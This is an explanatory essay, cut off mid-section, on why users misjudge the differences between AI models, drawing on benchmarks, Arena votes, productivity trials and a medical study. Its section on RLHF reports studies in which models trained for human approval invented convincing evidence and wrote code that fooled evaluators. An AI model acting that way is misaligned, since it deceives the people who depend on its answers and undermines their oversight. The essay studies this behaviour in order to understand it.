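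The AI Consumer Index, or ACE, is evidence that everyday requests can reveal differences between models. It has 400 tasks, with 100 each in shopping, food, gaming, and do-it-yourself repairs and crafts. In one example, a school concierge in Halifax, Canada, wants two laptops that can run a particular video game, have at least 512 GB of storage and cost no more than 800 dollars after tax.

Experts such as personal shoppers, chefs and tradespeople wrote the tasks and a checklist for each. A response scores nothing unless it meets the user's main goal, which in the laptop example is the price limit. It then earns a point for each requirement it meets. In shopping and gaming, it loses a point if it states a fact, such as a price, that its web sources do not support. The final score is the total divided by the number of requirements.

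Mercor ran ten models eight times on every task in November 2025. Scores ranged from 31.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.1% for GPT-5, a gap much larger than the margin of error of about three points on each score. On shopping tasks, scores ranged from 15.7% to 45.4%. The penalty for unsupported facts probably widened the spread, but scores on repairs and crafts, which had no such penalty, still differed by up to 19 points.

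Some of these differences would be obvious to a user. Models often gave links that did not work or did not support what they had written. On shopping links, GPT-5.1 had an average score of 15% and Gemini 3 Pro had minus 54%. Others would be easy to miss. In repair tasks, GPT-5 gave 58% of the safety warnings the experts wanted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 31%, but a user who does not know that a repair is dangerous will not notice a missing warning.

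ACE shows that tasks on everyday subjects can be hard. Any shopper might ask a model to find a cheap laptop that meets six technical requirements and give its current price, but this is hard for a model to do. Hard requests may therefore make up more of ordinary use than the small share of coding requests suggests.

How much larger is unclear, because ACE is not a random sample of what consumers ask either. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025) calls the tasks "realistic and challenging", and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that models still need better data. The experts' first prompts were short, and models left out things the experts expected, such as prices and links. Mercor then added instructions spelling out what a good answer should contain, which real users rarely do.

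The models also rank differently on ACE than on hard technical work. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice GPT-5's, but Opus scored only 38.3% on ACE, far behind both GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 52.9%. Consumers who noticed these differences would often have preferred the model that was weaker at long programming jobs.

Newer models have since replaced all ten, and Mercor's late 2026 list of benchmarks does not include ACE, so ACE's scores are a year out of date. A more recent test by the payments company Visa also found large differences. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. The shopper, also an AI agent, withheld some requirements, so the agents had to ask good questions. They bought something suitable 57% of the time. The two best, which ran on Google's Gemini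 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, succeeded 82% of the time. The five agents that cost most to run averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%.

For a business that places thousands of orders, a difference of 17 points is important and easy to measure. A household would need about 130 purchases with each agent to detect it. A person who receives the wrong television will notice, but they cannot tell from one bad purchase whether a more expensive agent would have chosen better.

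## Why people misjudge answers they cannot check

People can easily tell when they have the wrong television, but someone whose contract lacks a clause, or whose program fails only on very large files, may not find out for months. Many of the hard tasks on which models differ produce work like this, which looks finished to anyone who could not have done it themselves.

People who cannot tell whether an answer is correct tend to judge it by how fluent, long and confident it is, and by whether it agrees with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. These cues help somewhat when judging people, because someone who knows little about tax law will struggle to write three fluent pages about it. A language model can write fluently about almost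 any subject, so its fluency is a poor guide to whether it is right.

### How a real gap shrinks and a false one appears

Suppose a model gets a share c of its answers right, and a user accepts a share h of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of all answers that the user accepts is

approval = c × h + (1 − c) × f

In the earlier example, two models succeed on 20% and 60% of hard tasks. A user who can always tell right answers from wrong ones sees the full 40-point gap. A user who accepts 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones will approve 72% of the weaker model's answers and 76% of the stronger one's. The visible gap is the real gap multiplied by h − f, the difference between those two acceptance rates, which here is 0.1. This user would need about 1,900 tasks per model to detect the difference, compared with 20 for the user who can check.

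That calculation assumes that both models' mistakes are equally convincing. If the user accepted 80% of the weaker model's wrong answers and still only 70% of the stronger one's, the weaker model would get 80% approval, more than the stronger model, despite being 40 percentage points less accurate.

### Experiments with older models

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a series of these imitation models on nearly 90,000 examples of ChatGPT's output (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

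Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 31%, while the largest of the small models scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards. The training mostly changed the model's style. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and when ChatGPT used a list, the model also used one 81% of the time, up from 13%. On one question about machine learning, an imitation model gave an answer that was laid out like ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

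However, the crowd workers rated answers to different questions from those in the factual tests, so part of the 70% may be a ceiling effect. For example, a model can write a good birthday message without knowing who won the 1988 World Series. The crowd workers also noticed some differences in capability, since they gave higher ratings to imitation models built on larger base models.

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model to win people's approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training one model to predict people's judgments and then rewarding another for answers that the first scores highly. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right.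 In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
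| Reading | Predicted Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the second reading experiment, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They earned more for correct verdicts, so they had reason to be careful, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before.

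After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier version had sometimes switched sides partway through. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which indicates that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

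The result for Chatbot Arena preferences shows that tuning a model to win votes, as Meta did with Llama 4, can raise approval without raising capability. However, the experiment used small models and tight time limits, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled evaluators would have done better.

Both experiments used models far weaker than today's. Developers now check programming and mathematics answers automatically during training, which should make misleading answers less common in those fields than in writing or advice.

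Newer models can still produce work that looks better than it is. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source software project, review 296 changes written by AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, about half of those that passed the automated tests would not have made it into the project. Some were rejected for poor code quality, so a rejection does not always mean that the code failed to work. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and METR scaled the AI scores to allow for this inconsistency.

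The best current models also fall short when the judge knows what good work looks like. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

### Taking style out of Arena's votes

Length and formatting are easy to measure, so Arena can estimate how much they sway voters and remove that part from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, call this style control. It adds a term to the formula that turns a score difference D into an expected share of wins:

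P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + g × z)/400))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is the weight voters give it, estimated from the votes along with the models' scores. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore gives a much smaller z between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists.

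Suppose one model's answers are typically twice as long as another's, so that z is one-third, and the weight on length is 90 points. Length alone then gives the wordier model a 30-point advantage. If it was 30 points ahead on the ordinary leaderboard, the two would be level after style control.

After the 2024 rankings were adjusted for writing style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked among much stronger ones, dropped below most frontier models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the large Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama into third. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Some of the apparent closeness between small and large models in 2024 therefore came from the small models' writing style.

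LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, because recent models had become more expressive.

Style control can also remove credit for real merit. A worked explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, and the method cannot separate the two effects. Li and colleagues say that separating them would take randomized trials. Arena gives a similar warning about tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. The adjustment also does not correct for errors that voters miss, such as when one of two answers with the same length and layout rests on an invented statistic.

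### Professionals judging their own speed

Professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

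Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Experts' predictions were even further off. Economics experts predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers were otherwise reasonable judges of time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they used AI. But no developer did the same task both ways, so none of them could directly compare how long it took with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster.

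People who use only one AI model are in a similar position, because they never see how another model would have handled the same request. But the trial compared AI with no AI, not a stronger model with a weaker one, and it covered a small group working on large, mature projects they knew very well. It also measured the developers' mistake about time, not about whether the code was correct, which they were well able to judge.

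METR's later results suggest that AI has since begun to save developers time. Its follow-up study, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, though the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

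The true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much faster. If METR is right, the developers believed AI was speeding them up before it actually did.

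METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When the same workers were asked how much more valuable their work had become, their median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR prefers the question about value because AI can make people much faster at things that hardly matter, such as building an unneeded dashboard. On one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so these workers noticed an improvement over the year.

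Those figures may still be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The respondents were also not a representative sample, and only about 2% of the people contacted by email replied.

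METR's pilot comparing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 avoids some of these problems because participants could not choose their own tasks and the researchers measured results instead of asking for impressions.

### When checking is easier than doing

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, even if they could never have found them. If most hard tasks were this easy to check, users would not need expertise to see which model was better. Running code, following sources and asking a second model can each make an answer easier to check, within limits.

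Running a program is a good way to check it when its faults are easy to trigger. If a program fails on 30% of inputs, two tests chosen at random will miss the fault 49% of the time, and ten will miss it less than 3% of the time. But people do not choose tests at random. In a pilot for the Wen study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large numbers and long strings of text. A program that fails only on large inputs will pass any number of tests like these. The tests that came with the problems, about 34 for each, caught faults that the evaluators missed.

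More thorough tests do not fully fix this either, as the maintainers' rejections show. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution, so they can fail a program that solves the problem another way. A user comparing two models by test results could then prefer the worse one.

Sources are most useful for checking claims that they state outright, such as a price or a filing deadline, and less useful when an answer depends on a whole document. Wen's evaluators had the passage beside the model's argument, but they had only three minutes, and reading the passage at a normal speed would have taken about 15. Searching a source for a quotation will expose one that the model invented, but not a genuine one that the next paragraph contradicts.

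A second model can read the whole document in seconds, but its agreement is weaker evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and are still right only 80% of the time.

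Older AI judges shared some human weaknesses. GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models followed the same pattern as those of Gudibande's crowd workers, though GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT slightly more. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Current models are much better reviewers, and OpenAI says that flaws in coding tests are easier to detect now than a short time ago. But if a user needs the strongest model to check a weaker one's work, the strongest model is still useful to them.

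Another kind of automatic check examines a model's internal activity instead of its answer. An earlier detector was almost perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues built a similar detector, but it did little better than chance on the model they had trained for approval.

A person who follows a chatbot's advice on diet or retirement savings may never learn whether different advice would have served them better. Economists call a product like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A model's safety is another example.

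Checking an answer takes time, even when a check exists. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. AI agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review became a bottleneck, so the firms' software output rose less than their programmers' productivity. Programmers at these firms had colleagues whose job included checking the code, but someone using a chatbot alone has to check its answers themselves, and is likely to skip this when an answer already sounds right.

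## How people rate models, and how their standards rise

Most people who use a chatbot see one answer, with no second answer to compare it with. Developers and researchers usually ask them to rate the chatbot. These ratings often fail to distinguish models that differ in capability, and people's standards also change over time.

### Satisfaction ratings

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven chat assistants in late 2025 and received 388 responses. In the survey's second wave, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.80 for Claude (45 people), 3.78 for ChatGPT (139) and 3.78 for DeepSeek (40). Paying ChatGPT users were hardly more satisfied than non-paying ones (3.87 against 3.72).

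The respondents chose which products they used and what they used them for. A programmer who uses Claude for code and a student who uses ChatGPT for essays may both give a 4, even if one model is more capable than the other. People who disliked an assistant had probably stopped using it. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used a chatbot daily, so the sample did not represent the general public.

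For technical tasks, Claude's users rated it 4.00 and Gemini's users rated it 3.19, a wider gap than in overall satisfaction (3.80 against 3.51). Overall satisfaction with ChatGPT was 4.16 among people who had started with it as their first AI assistant and 2.82 among those who came to it from another. This gap between users of the same assistant is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of the seven assistants.

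Hiding the model's name keeps brand loyalty from affecting ratings, but the ratings can still cluster near the top of the scale. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned crowd workers to chat with one of six unnamed models for 10 to 15 minutes on any topic. In the 1,206 sessions they kept, the models' average ratings ranged from 4.38 to 4.71 out of 5, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

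An AI interviewer also asked the participants about the chat, and a language model scored their answers from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). The scores for general impressions averaged only 1.97. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest direct rating but the second-lowest score for general impressions. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the six at competition mathematics, had the lowest direct rating. It displayed its long reasoning before each answer, which some people liked and others wanted to be optional. Liu and colleagues concluded that the numerical ratings were not sensitive enough to distinguish the models.

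### Why a small study cannot show that models are equal

In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, Volf and Frederiksen (2026) tested whether people notice a larger model when they talk to a robot, in this case an animated face on a laptop. Nineteen people each had three two-minute conversations with it, one with each of three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-VL (4, 8 and 30 billion parameters). They showed no significant preference for the largest model in intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment or humor.

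The largest model had little chance to do better in these conversations. The conversations had no goal, and the researchers had instructed all three models to be funny and to keep most replies under two sentences. Each model also kept the same face color throughout, so a preference for a color could have hidden a preference for a model or been mistaken for one. Volf and Frederiksen expect larger models to do better in longer conversations or on complicated customer complaints.

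With 19 people, the study could also have missed a strong preference. If each person had simply chosen between the largest and smallest models, at least 15 of the 19 would have had to pick the same one for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If 65% of people in general preferred the larger model, a study of this size would detect that preference only about 15% of the time. About five people in six would have to prefer the larger model for the chance of detection to reach 80%. This is a rough guide, because ratings and rankings carry more information than a single choice, but the lack of a significant preference in this study doesn't rule out one that many users would notice.

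Participants who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence, with a correlation of about 0.6, which is one sign that some participants did notice a difference between the models. This was an exploratory result from 19 people, so it needs repeating, but it fits Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and get more out of AI.

To show that two models are practically equal, researchers have to choose the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. The survey of chat assistants did not do this. Its averages and spreads imply that the true difference between Claude and ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 0.33 points in ChatGPT's favor to 0.37 in Claude's. This range rules out a full-point gap but not a quarter-point one.

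A larger study with newer models had the same problem. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined whether talking to AI shifts people's values. In it, 150 people discussed a stranger's dilemma, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The screen identified all three only as an AI assistant. Participants then rated the assistant on seven measures, including intelligence, trust and response quality, and none differed significantly between models. The largest gap was 0.70 points, just under the 0.73 that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. Rahman and colleagues therefore say they do not treat such a result as evidence of no effect.

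They also had 50 people read a fixed AI-written passage instead of conversing with the assistant. These people rated the assistant only slightly lower overall than those who had a conversation, and the difference was not significant. If people rate a live conversation and a page of text almost the same, their ratings are unlikely to be a good measure of the model's capability.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) pools studies that compared the empathy of chatbots' and clinicians' replies to patients. GPT-4 received significantly higher empathy ratings than the clinicians and GPT-3.5 did not, but the difference between the two models was not significant (P = 0.16). The data do not establish that GPT-4 was more empathetic than GPT-3.5 or that the two were equal, though people could easily misread them either way.

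### When the weaker model scores higher

Ratings can also favor the weaker model. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that people "tended to prefer" GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o. The researchers, who work at the freelancing site Upwork, hired professional writers to script conversations about tasks such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. Language models wrote their own next line at each point in the conversation, and five people compared each model's line with the writer's, without knowing where either came from. A closer look at 60 cases where the two models' scores differed suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

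This is weaker evidence of a preference than it sounds, because the raters scored how closely a model's line matched the writer's in content and style and did not choose between the two models. Their instructions also capped the content score at 3 out of 5 for a reply that contained everything in the writer's line but was wordier, so the scoring rules penalized GPT-4o for wordiness. When the raters judged whether a line was a reasonable way to continue, nearly all the models did about equally well.

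Subasic and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B on other conversations from the same writers, which raised its content and style scores by about 40%, to roughly the level of GPT-5. The model had learned to sound like the writers, much as the imitation models of 2023 had learned to sound like ChatGPT.

Some ratings do separate a stronger model from a weaker one. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) collected more than 100 ten-minute spoken conversations with each of several voice assistants. On a six-point scale, overall satisfaction averaged 4.98 for the audio version of GPT-4o and 3.69 for that of the smaller GPT-4o mini. The larger model scored higher even though people complained most about its delays. But when separate programs converted users' speech to text for GPT-4o mini and its replies back to speech, its score rose to 4.51, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap. Much of the difference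 people noticed was therefore probably in how well each system handled speech.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, many users immediately noticed the change, mostly in the model's personality. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, users complained within hours that the new model was cold, less creative and "robotic". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option a day after retiring it. It also promised to make GPT-5 warmer and added four preset personalities.

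GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4o by the usual measures. It scored 74.9% on a test of real programming tasks, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also deliberately made GPT-5 less inclined to flatter and agree with users, and the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

Users see a model's manner in every reply, even to easy requests, but they see a gain in programming ability only when they ask for a program. That probably explains why personality dominated the complaints. But some people who complained could see the gain in capability and did not need it. One Reddit user accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and coding but wanted help with fiction, and found GPT-4o better for that. Others were angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

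The complaints do not show how common these views were, since satisfied users had little reason to post. Users also knew the model had changed, which may have led some to look for faults. An anonymous developer therefore built a website where people could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 blind, over 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, though many still preferred GPT-4o.

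This is informal evidence, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result. Even 20 comparisons are few, and someone who picked at random would get a split of 13 to 7 or wider about a quarter of the time. The developer used GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, so the site did not test the model at its strongest. The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise they were too easy to tell apart. That made the comparison of content fairer, but it removed some of the differences in style that people had complained about.

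### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Users often say that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes it has, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, researchers need people to judge unchanged models over a long period without knowing which ones they are. Arena's voters did this by accident, because the site kept using unchanged versions of many models.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models that were expected to stay the same. Some were dated versions that developers had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were open-weight models released only once. The main measure was how often voters chose "both are bad".

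In the researchers' account, a voter perceives the two answers as having qualities a and b and has a minimum standard r. The voter rejects both when

max(a, b) < r

so the better of the two still falls short. If r rises, rejections become more common even when the answers are as good as before. Whether the voter prefers A or B depends on how a compares with b, so that choice should change little.

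The votes fit this prediction. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose for every pair, and it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% for the group as a whole, although the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones on average.

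Rankings stayed stable in 2024. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend. Over those seven and a half months, that share could have moved by at most about two points in either direction, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points. In 2023, by contrast, the stronger model's share fell at first, when there were few votes, and leveled off only around December.

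### Other explanations for the rise

Voters might have begun to ask harder questions, or different people might have begun voting. Developers might have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, or Arena might have changed its website. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by adjusting for it or by counting only the votes it should not affect.

| Votes used | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
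|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
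| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise persists in every row. Answer length matters because a new hidden instruction or a lower output limit would usually change it. The last three rows show that individual voters became harsher and that newcomers started with higher standards than earlier newcomers, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise.

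Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so they probably raised their expectations gradually rather than reacting briefly to the contrast between one answer and the next.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that people's questions got harder. The public log contains labels for each prompt but not its text, and people may have learned to probe models' weaknesses in ways the labels miss. For prompts that many people repeated, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were too few of these votes for statistical significance. The log also identifies voters by network address, so two people in one household can look like a single voter.

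We also cannot tell from the votes whether people demanded better answers or became better at spotting flaws in them. In the formula, higher demands raise r and closer scrutiny lowers a and b, but either change produces the same votes. However, people did not get better at picking the stronger model in 2024, as they might have if they had become better at spotting flaws.

### Better models, similar satisfaction

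While standards rose, the models on Arena improved greatly. In a side-by-side test, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that rejected both answers barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

The August figure somewhat overstates how much rising standards offset the gains. It was the highest monthly share of the period (the lowest was 13.8%), and the August data stop mid-month, just after a surge in traffic that brought a jump in rejections. Gostev's figure of about 9% for recent votes between top-25 models suggests that models have since improved faster than standards have risen, though the 2024 votes also included many weaker models.

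Developers can use unchanged models to check whether a chatbot has become worse or its users have become stricter. Suppose users reject 15% of a chatbot's answers in January and 22% in June. If rejections of unchanged reference models rose by six points over the same months, only one point of the chatbot's seven-point rise would be due to the chatbot itself. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models. Without the correction, 17 of them seemed to have become significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After subtracting the trend in votes on other models, the average decline fell to 0.19 points a month.

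Correcting ratings for users' rising standards helps show whether the model has changed, but not whether its users are satisfied. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did a year ago, their dissatisfaction is real even though the chatbot is the same. A developer that keeps its public model fixed for safety reasons should therefore expect more complaints over time, including from people who could not say which rival is more capable.

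The number of users a developer disappoints by holding back may depend on what other developers do. If people's standards rise because they use better models elsewhere, a developer that holds back alone will disappoint its users more than if its rivals held back too. If standards rise because people get used to AI, holding back together would do less to prevent disappointment. The Arena data cannot separate these causes because the models improved almost steadily over time. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate them, in which people work with either stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers.

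## Why a stronger model need not give its user better results

People who cannot tell two models apart might still get better results from the stronger one. That depends partly on the users, who have to ask the right question, recognize a good answer and act on it.

Suppose someone has a sore calf after a long journey and asks a chatbot what to do. They first have to describe the problem, including the journey, which may not seem relevant to them. The model then has to recognize that the cause could be a blood clot rather than a pulled muscle. If it mentions both, the person has to take the clot seriously and see a doctor the same day.

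Write d for the chance that the user describes the problem well enough, m for the chance that the model then answers correctly, s for the chance that the user picks out the right answer, and a for the chance that they act on it properly. The chance of a good result is

success = d × m × s × a

If d and s are both 70% and a is 90%, users get a good result 40% of the time from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 26% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. The 30-point gap between the models shrinks to 13 points in their users' results.

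This assumes that users lose the same share of both models' answers. But a stronger model may ask better questions, which raises d, and users may correct a weaker model's mistakes.

### A medical trial with three models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches its users. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

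The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

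| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition named, alone | Relevant condition mentioned when talking to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Across all four groups, participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and no AI group differed significantly from the control group. People with AI were worse at naming relevant conditions than people without it. They named one in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high.

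The trial's main comparisons were between each AI group and the control group, and between each AI group and its own model, but the published figures also allow a rough comparison between the AI groups. On the course of action, each AI group scored within about two points of the control group, so any two AI groups were at most about four points apart. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points. A trial with groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight points, so this one could have missed a smaller benefit from the better model.

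The results for conditions give more reason to think that the user groups differed. GPT-4o's users named an average of 0.42 to 0.54 relevant conditions (95% confidence interval), and Command R+'s users named 0.34 to 0.43. Those ranges barely overlap, which suggests that GPT-4o's users did better, just as GPT-4o did better than Command R+ when the models were tested alone. But Llama 3 scored highest alone, and its users' average fell between those of the other two groups.

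Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

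Users also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users' final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were little better than random. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident".

The scoring probably exaggerates the drop in performance from model to user. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favors a model that lists several over a person who names one. Participants were also reading about an illness rather than experiencing it. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or they might panic and describe them worse.

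Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores for a given scenario and model did not predict real users' scores at all. A developer who relied on simulated users would have missed most of the problem.

### Newer models on vague complaints

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer models and human participants. Tests without people can at least show whether newer models ask for missing information, if the format lets them ask. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticize a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, because the study's exam-style format suppressed clarifying questions.

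In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripted cases that began with vague messages (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One patient had a sore leg and thought they might have pulled a muscle. All three models suggested treatments for muscle strain before asking anything about the risk of a blood clot.

Across the four cases, nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 asked at least three useful questions, but these sometimes came after the advice, and a patient reassured by the first paragraph might never reach them. When the researchers added a general instruction to ask first, none of the 12 replies began with home-care advice. But for a vomiting patient who turned out to have diabetes, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness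 or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction.

This demonstration used four cases that the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, and they ran each case once per model and condition. It still suggests that developers can fix part of the first step with better instructions, without making the model more capable.

### How users narrow the gap

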